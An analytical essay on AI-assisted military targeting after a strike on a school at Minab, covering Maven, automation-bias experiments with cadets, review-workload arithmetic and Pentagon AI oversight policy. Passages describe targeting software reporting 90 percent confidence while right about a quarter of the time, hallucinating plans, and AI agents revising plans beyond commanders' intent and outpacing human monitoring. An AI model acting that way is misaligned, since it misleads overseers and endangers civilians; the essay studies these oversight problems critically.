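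An essay reposted by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee, apparently the one that the historian Kevin T. Baker published in March 2026, blames the children's deaths on how targeting was organised, not on a chatbot. It argues that people had failed to update a database, while others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". On this view, asking whether a human or a machine made the mistake overlooks how the two combined. An old record becomes dangerous when a headquarters can turn thousands of such records into strike plans faster than anyone can check them.

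This argument explains more of the evidence than the others. It accounts for the lost note, the bypassed alerts and the absent review team without requiring a software malfunction. It also explains why the investigators found a series of missed opportunities and no single culprit.

Speed may still have mattered less than the essay suggests. The Kabul strike in 2021 also rested on a misidentification, and in 1988, long before such software existed, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Without Maven, Centcom might have prepared a shorter target list for the first day, but the Minab site might well have been on it because the IRGC's navy was a priority. Correcting the record would have saved the school regardless of how quickly targets were selected.

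### Using AI to find the errors

Albergotti reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the investigators. He argues that AI can take in far more information than people can, and that a closer look at satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. He writes that the military was then using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets and applied it less to static sites already on its lists.

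Since the strike, Palantir has built functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to assess, because the source gave no figures for targets examined, false alarms or strikes called off.

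A rough calculation shows why such a tool could be worth having. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets on a list have become civilian sites. The software flags nine of them and also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. At 15 minutes each, checking the 59 flagged targets would take about 15 hours, or two working days for Centcom's single civilian harm specialist. Checking the whole list by hand would take 250 hours.

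The tool would still miss one civilian site, and staff who trusted it would be unlikely to look for that site. Before the strike, some staff wrongly expected Maven to catch stale data. The new functions make that expectation more reasonable, but they could also make people less careful with targets the software doesn't flag. The Pentagon would therefore need to keep checking a sample of unflagged targets by hand and record how many errors it finds.

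Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that only copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. In his experience, militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". He worried more about whether anyone checks a strike's results than about whether a person or a machine made the decision.

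Better detection alone would also not have been enough at Minab. An analyst or a surveillance tool had already detected the changes, and the targeting platform had already flagged its data as old. Saving the school would have required the note to reach the target's main record and the alert to block approval until someone had looked at a current image.

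## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

When critics say that AI makes targeting careless, officials usually answer that a human still decides. Admiral Cooper said so about the strikes on Iran, and the Israeli military says so about its Gospel and Lavender systems. How much protection this gives depends on how often the person notices the machine's mistakes. Researchers have measured this by giving people bad advice and counting how many follow it, mostly with civilians and recently with future US Army officers.

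### Planning against the clock in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has compared software with its own people in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first round, in April 2025, operators and software developers spent two weeks building prototype tools together, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

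The second round, in July, showed a large gain in speed but none in quality. Henley (2025), who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved, writes that the software needed under ten seconds to make a recommendation and generated about 30 times as many options as people working without it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance". For one tool, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. The Air Force projected that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent.

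Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would not work. A person who read one every 30 seconds would need two and a half hours to read all 300, so in practice software would have to choose which ones people saw. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiasm with a more measured assessment by a speaker at a conference days later. Hallucinations are false outputs that a model presents as correct.

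Results were much better in the third round, in September. Six industry teams and one Air Force team built tools that propose whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber along with the refuelling and electronic support it needs. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations this time.

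The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The best human team presumably did better than 48 percent, and the average tool did worse than 97 percent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, which put the people at a disadvantage. Henley doesn't report how many people took part, how many plans they made or how the judges defined "viable". A Department of War release on the second round says the test conditions resembled real battle management, but in the third round staff had to add weather effects by hand. The tools may have improved between July and September, or the tasks and scoring may have changed.

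Neither round tested approval. The Air Force would have had to give officers the machine's plans and count how many bad ones they accepted. Suppose the best tool makes one plan a minute and a human team makes one every 19 minutes. In an hour, the tool would produce 60 plans, about two of them unworkable, and the team would produce three, with one or two unworkable. The number of bad plans is similar, but an officer would have to find the tool's two among 60.

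First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools. She described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Someone who has to finish a plan will probably notice its faults, while an officer who only has to accept a target has less reason to look for mistakes.

### When the advice is wrong

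Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) is the largest study of these tendencies in a military setting. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, except in some rounds, they received advice from a supposed AI program or human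 analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff trust the software more without making them better at judging it.

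Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recruited by emailing 529 cadets on a compulsory course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

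| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Cadets followed bad advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9 percent. These headline figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed advice that was wrong. The third row is more useful because it covers only wrong advice. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. In that model, cadets followed a wrong recommendation about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six.

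The last row is harder to interpret because it probably includes many people who had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to take good advice. They describe their analysis as limited to cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 people, with five easier rounds each and AI advice in 45 percent of them, would give about 1,580 rounds with AI advice in total, almost exactly the number in the table.

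The measure of automation bias has the same problem. A participant who independently made the same mistake as the AI didn't switch answers and so doesn't count as biased, even though in a targeting cell the wrong target would still go forward.

The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in real life if tested systems are better, but in the experiment the advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as extensively tested, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on the description. Similarly, relying on a contractor's assurance about testing protects an officer only if the assurance is true.

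Training also may not explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets scored 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the civilians. The advantage remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and they argue that the date matters little for a task based on wing shapes. But they acknowledge that they can't prove the cause.

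In a 2024 study by Holbrook and colleagues, participants made simulated decisions to kill, with advice from a deliberately unreliable robot. They reversed their decision in most cases when the robot's advice contradicted it. These participants were uncertain about what they had seen, whereas those in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide. Together, the two results suggest that reviewers resist bad advice better when they have something to check it against.

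### From an aircraft quiz to a targeting staff

Unlike the participants, real targeting staff can ask a colleague or request another image, they know that a mistake may kill someone, and they usually have more than ten seconds. These differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate the problem.

Other differences suggest that the experiments may understate how readily people accept wrong recommendations. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, which gave attentive participants good reason to distrust it. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has accepted 200 correct recommendations in a row expects the next one to be correct too. Better software may therefore make fewer errors but also make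 each one harder to catch. The cadets also spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, so it provides little evidence of how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift.

The aircraft test didn't measure errors of omission. Some staff at Minab reportedly expected Maven to flag old information, so the lack of a warning may have reassured them. A test of that problem would have to include errors that the software doesn't flag.

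Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that it showed a way forward. He and his colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. Until someone does, the West Point result is best read as encouraging evidence that some future officers can resist bad advice on a simple task, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of Central Command's staff.

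Kahn and colleagues also warn that an organisation can order its people to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies. The procedure would then cause mistakes even if no individual were biased. They interpret Lavender this way. They think reports that officers had only seconds for each name were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Both explanations could be true, because a lower threshold puts more wrong names on the list and a 20-second check removes few of them.

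Too little trust in the software can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. A headquarters that trained its staff only to doubt the software could cause more errors of this kind.

### Fourteen minutes or three

Katrina Manson's account of the Army targeter who went from distrusting Maven to clicking "accept, accept, accept" is still the best-known description of a real reviewer at work. According to GZERO Media, she is more broadly concerned that the process now moves so fast that staff are losing the ability to cross-check.

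The targeter's account is one man's experience, and the targets he accepted may all have been correct. Telling a good reviewer from a careless one requires knowing how many of the recommended targets were wrong and how many of those the reviewer rejected.

An invented example shows why the number of items matters. Twenty reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without a break, for a total of 14,400 minutes. They first receive 1,000 items a day and later 5,000, the daily capacities reported for Maven before and after it gained language models. In both cases, 5 percent of the items are wrong. We assume that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors at the slower pace and 60 percent at the faster one.

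| | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each item | 14.4 min | 2.9 min |
| Wrong items | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong items caught | 40 | 150 |
| Wrong items missed | 10 | 100 |

The number of missed errors rises tenfold, from 10 to 100. Reviewing 5,000 items at the same 80 percent catch rate would raise it fivefold, to 50, and the shorter check doubles that. Hiring 80 more reviewers would restore the 14.4 minutes per item but would still leave 50 missed errors. To get back to ten, the reviewers would have to catch 96 percent of errors in less than three minutes per item, or the software's error rate would have to fall to a tenth of its current level, 0.5 percent of items.

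The two catch rates are assumptions. The aircraft experiments can't supply measured rates because they don't isolate the effect of time. They varied difficulty through both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden. A real staff might lose less accuracy than the assumed rates imply, especially if the software removes clerical work without reducing the checking.

### Using the saved time on hard cases

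Defenders of automation can reply that if software handles the routine cases, reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Extending the example can test this argument.

Suppose the software sorts the 5,000 items into 4,000 that look easy and 1,000 that look hard. Reviewers spend one minute on each easy item, which leaves 10.4 minutes for each hard one. They catch 30 percent of the errors in the easy pile and 80 percent in the hard pile. The share of all errors they catch depends on how well the software sorts.

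| Share of the 250 errors in the hard pile | Missed in the hard pile | Missed in the easy pile | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| 60% | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 80% | 40 | 35 | 75 |

If the software puts 80 percent of the errors in the hard pile, the reviewers miss 75 errors instead of 100 in the same amount of time. If it sorts no better than chance, they miss 150, because they review most of the errors for only one minute each. On these assumptions, sorting helps only if the hard pile contains more than 60 percent of the errors.

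The software therefore has to report low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. The experimental targeting program that reported 90 percent confidence while being right about 25 percent of the time would sort most of its mistakes into the easy cases. An outdated record can also make a mistaken target look easy. The Minab site might well have looked easy because it was a fixed location with an official classification.

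Commanders also have to let reviewers use the time that faster sorting saves. If they instead raise the daily total to 10,000 items, reviewers who still spend a minute on each of 8,000 easy items will have only 3.2 minutes for each hard one. Review can be both fast and careful only if someone limits the number of items or adds staff as it grows.

### What the reviewer never sees

The errors described so far all appeared on a reviewer's screen. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says the main danger of military AI is that people rely too much on what a system shows them. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks the more serious loss of judgement can happen before anything reaches the reviewer.

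*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes automation bias from the triage trap, in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander with automation bias looks at several plausible targets and picks the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already discarded the others, so the commander can only approve or refuse the one target on the screen. Training commanders to be more sceptical does little to solve this, because they don't know the other options exist. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or how uncertain its recommendation is, even if this takes longer.

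Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was watching hotel surveillance cameras when an opponent in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head down. The program ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage only because another sensor suggested that the man had left, and then recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert presents this as an illustration, and one exercise can't show how often such misses happen.

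Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, extends the argument to AI agents. In such a system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent can decide which sensors to redirect, how to reconcile conflicting reports, when it has enough evidence and whether to consult a person. It may also treat two similar scenes differently because of something stored in its memory.

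Davidovic argues that human judgement counts as control only if it is a key part of the explanation for why a force hit one target and not another. Combining and interpreting intelligence often determines that choice. If an AI agent does this work, the judgement of the person who approves the result may explain very little of the choice. She concludes that using such agents to fuse data or manage a battle in lethal operations is incompatible with the human judgement that international proposals require.

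One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent which keeps revising its own plan can end up too far from what its developers or the commander intended. Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic doubts that they could follow so many decisions in real time without another AI to interpret them, which would raise the same question about the second system.

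Davidovic's conclusion may be too broad. Commanders have always depended on analysts who discard most of the intelligence before anyone senior sees it, and few people would say that this ends human control. But analysts can explain what they left out and why, and it is harder to get a reliable explanation from a language model. Her argument is strongest where the commander sees only the agent's summary, and weaker where someone with time to consider other possibilities independently checks the proposed target against the original images. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents, so her argument is partly a warning about future systems.

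On 16 September 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took evidence from five witnesses at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The experiments support this concern, but none measures how often approval fails to keep people in control in a working headquarters.

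Critics disagree about the remedy. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and governments to stop providing AI for the kill chain. Talbert would keep the software and slow down selected decisions. He accepts that missile defence may leave no time for this, but thinks deliberate strikes usually leave enough.

Besides requiring alternatives on the screen, Talbert proposes that one person find the target and another authorise the attack. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgement, and questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. Before a strike, the person authorising it would state in one sentence why the target qualified. Talbert admits that these measures need staff and time, and that people under pressure may carry them out without thinking. He gives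 no results from a targeting cell that has tried them. A headquarters could test them by planting known errors in a practice queue and counting how many its reviewers caught with and without each safeguard.

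## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the checks around it

Whether a headquarters tests its own reviewers depends partly on what its superiors ask it to report. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the bombing of Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US armed forces what to report about AI. Most of his measures concern how quickly they adopt it, and none is an error rate or a count of civilian harm. The best-known American rule on military AI doesn't fill this gap because it covers autonomous weapons, and most targeting software is not an autonomous weapon.

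### What the strategy counts

Hegseth's strategy is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also been called since September 2025. He orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force and starts seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

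| What officials must track | Deadline or frequency | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of new AI models | Within 30 days of public release | How soon users get the newest commercial models |
| First demonstrations | Within six months, by 9 July | Whether each project has something to show its users |
| Deployment velocity and operational cycle time | Monthly | How fast projects field software and complete their work |
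| Usage and mission impact | Continuing; the main basis for future funding | How much people use a system and what it contributes |

Hegseth leaves the Pentagon's AI office to define "mission impact", which could include accuracy, measured by how many recommended targets were correct. But usage is much easier to count, and it was the measure the Pentagon published about Maven during the war with Iran. Since future funding depends mainly on these measures, anyone running a programme has a reason to get more people to log in, whether or not the software helps them.

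Hegseth also ordered a funding review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. That could discourage comparisons of targeting with and without the software, and most claims about faster targeting lack such a comparison.

The 30-day rule makes testing harder as the number of suppliers grows. On 1 May, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, there would be 32 models a year, or about one every 11 days, and two or three would be inside their 30-day window at any time. Testers would have to start again with each one, because a new model can fail in ways the old one did not.

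Kane and Chaudhry point to a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from April 2025 and tests what models can recall, while Maven's users mostly ask about documents and sensor data in front of the model. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model misleads a targeting officer. But they show that error rates vary widely between tasks, which is a good reason to test a model on the job it will do.

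Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not said where the projects stood. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge the strategy even by its own measures of speed.

### What the board may waive

Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and may waive any requirement not in a statute. The strategy's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, the security approvals software needs before it can run on military networks, and rules on sharing data. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

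Some of these barriers should be removed. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but say the removal of many non-statutory obstacles is long overdue. An analyst who spends the day copying data by hand because two offices won't connect their systems has less time to check a target.

But the board can also waive useful safeguards, including any test that Pentagon policy requires but Congress has not written into law. The board can't waive the duty to verify a target, which comes from the law of war, but it could waive a test of whether a program helps people carry out that duty. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

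### A permanent Maven and a presidential memorandum

In the memo of 9 March that made Maven a program of record, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg described AI-enabled decision-making as "the cornerstone of our strategy" for connecting the services, according to CSIS. He also moved oversight of the software to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), he made Maven permanent to provide "stable funding and resourcing". A permanent budget entry makes Maven harder to cancel and gives Congress a regular occasion to ask how well the software works.

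President Trump then made rapid AI adoption the policy for all national security agencies. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, titling its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

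As safeguards, Trump requires in NSPM-11 that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing them. Kane and Chaudhry object that he named no office to lead this assurance work and directed no money to it. They are mostly right, although the National Security Agency's director is helping to write the test methods. The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's strategy, not from NSPM-11 as they write. In the memorandum, Trump only asks for new models "without delay".

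The accountability section makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and violations of Americans' privacy, but it does not mention strikes on the wrong target. Trump refers to civilian harm only in the introduction, where he says AI can help reduce it. His definition of AI incident response covers degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks on the system. It does not clearly cover Maven's part at Minab, where Maven passed on an old record.

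### A directive for weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon revised it in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the original version, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that can attack "without further intervention by a human operator".

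Maven is decision-support software, so it doesn't meet that definition. The directive also sets rules for semi-autonomous weapons, but its purpose is to prevent weapon failures that lead to "unintended engagements". The mistake at Minab was in the target record, so a review of the missile's autonomy would not have found it.

Under the plain wording, human approval keeps the whole arrangement out of the category of autonomous weapons, whether it takes 20 seconds or an hour. If commanders removed that approval and connected the software directly to a weapon, the combined system would count as an autonomous weapon.

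In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. This is hard to accept as a guarantee, because the directive's own definition describes weapons that need no further human action.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was concerned that the department would move too fast and wrote to Hegseth to ask what it was considering. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was less worried because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.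 An update would affect Maven only if the Pentagon extended the directive from weapons to the software that chooses what they attack.

### Three people and a memo

Targeting software falls under the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidelines, which set out six tenets covering areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The guidelines date from a 2021 memo and are weaker than a formal directive. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review of them, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day".

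GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) counts 378 uses of AI across the department and examines how well the guidelines work. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least the first steps toward following the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

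Ten projects are under 3 percent of the total, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these problems are. The evidence on staffing is firmer. By February 2026 the division responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts, and officials doubted they would fill the rest. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council that brings the offices together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time.

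The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill the staffing gap and give the council a formal charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

Hegseth has also cut the office that checks whether new weapons and systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 he ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said the cut would remove duplicated work and save money. But it also leaves fewer people to oversee realistic tests, which are the best way to find out how a program like Maven performs in fog, on unfamiliar ground or with an old database.

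Testing can be compatible with speed. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes another GAO report, which makes 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies, partly so that troops get new weapons sooner. Testers who join a project early can catch faults while they are still cheap to fix.

### The office that changed its name

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, websites and job titles. Under the order, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which manages Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name did not change any regulations or reflect a technical advance.

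The office's redesigned website named fewer of its leaders than earlier versions had. In late November the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and his deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven programme and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," said Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now heads an AI company.

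At the end of 2026, the public could not learn from the office that manages the main US targeting software who was responsible for it. Reorganisations often leave websites out of date, and the Pentagon may restore the names.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress can create checks that the Barrier Removal Board can't waive. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper for programme managers, covers both the act's binding requirements and Hegseth's 30-day rule. Managers have to satisfy both, but the act takes precedence over Hegseth's memo if they conflict.

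A legislative clause collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory gives the defense secretary 30 days to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver of Directive 3000.09, including the reason, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last. This would give Congress a useful record of decisions about autonomous weapons. The secretary would not have to report a Barrier Removal Board decision to skip a test of targeting software unless it also waived the directive.

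The Senate's draft of the 2027 act goes further, according to NOTUS. It would bar the armed forces from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or from using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second rule could apply to Maven, because it covers attack planning and is not limited to autonomous weapons. The draft would also write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, and require reports to Congress on incidents and safety tests.

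But the draft does not explain what human judgment would have to involve, so a commander could argue that a 20-second approval qualifies. To settle the question, Congress would have to specify something an inspector could check, such as access to the original image or a recorded reason for each approval.

Section 917 of the Senate draft would also authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command would have its own authority over operational testing. That could shorten testing, since the people who use the weapons would run the trials, but it would also let a command that wants a weapon in service judge whether the weapon is ready. The House draft had no such provision, and in mid-November it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the 2027 act.

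### A supplier's terms as a limit

A company's contract can restrict what the military does with its software. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute over such restrictions while renegotiating a July 2025 contract. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. The Pentagon had previously accepted terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop them.

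A government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations its forces may carry out, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during a war. A company can also reasonably refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, especially when the customer has already agreed to limits on those uses.

The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires its contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by June.

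Neither of the disputed restrictions would have prevented Maven from using Claude to rank targets for a person to approve, so they were a narrow check on decision-support software. Hegseth's strategy now requires "any lawful use" language in all new AI contracts, so that they contain no such restrictions. Trump went further in NSPM-11, which bars any company from keeping the ability to disable or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations links this clause to the dispute, according to a summary from Fudan University. If suppliers can no longer set limits, the remaining limits will come from law and the Pentagon's own policies.

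### Delay and error

Defenders of the strategy argue that slow approval also leads to deaths. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth complains of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years. Their argument applies to safety improvements as well as to weapons. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that spot outdated target records. A year-long approval process would have left staff without them for that year.

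Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" is harder to defend as a general rule, because he estimates neither risk. A headquarters might, for example, fail to catch 100 wrong targets a month with its current model and 60 with a new one. But the new model might also have a hidden fault that would let through another 500 in the first month, before anyone noticed. A month of testing would find the fault.

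Waiting for the test allows 40 errors that the new model could have prevented. Deploying the model immediately causes an average of 500 errors multiplied by the chance of a fault. Immediate deployment therefore prevents more errors if that chance is below 8 percent, but above that the headquarters should test first. A military could estimate the chance by recording how often its tests find serious faults in new models, so it would have to keep testing to learn when skipping a test is safe.

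The example leaves out the soldiers a faster system might save, and counting them would favour early deployment. It also leaves out Kane and Chaudhry's point that hurried deployment can slow adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and then stop using it. Owen Daniels of CSET made a related point when he told Military Times that responsible AI should mean "the same as operationally effective AI".

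The other main defence is that existing law and command responsibility still apply. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is correct and sensible, since a commander should not be able to blame a program. Horowitz is fairly relaxed about updating the directive, but he still wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

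Command responsibility works only if someone investigates a mistake and can find out who made which decision. By late November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry into the Minab strike or confirmed who ran the Maven programme. Command responsibility also tends to apply after people have died, while tests and published error rates can help a commander avoid the mistake.

### What to measure and publish

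Hegseth requires a monthly report on the speed of each priority project. Officials could add measures of quality to that report, and much of the data should already exist in the software.

The report should start with error rates for each set of conditions. Suppose Maven labels 1,000 objects and gets 84 percent right. It could have been right on 90 percent of 900 clear images and only 30 percent of 100 foggy ones. An officer who knows only the average would trust the software far too much in fog. The report should break down the rates by weather, terrain, type of target and age of the underlying record, and identify the model version tested.

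Review time is also easy to record, but its average can mislead too. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 20 minutes on each of ten others, the average is 2 minutes 18 seconds, even though most targets got almost no attention. Officials should publish the median and the share of targets that reviewers approved in under a minute. Someone should also ask why a strike planned days ahead got only a very short review.

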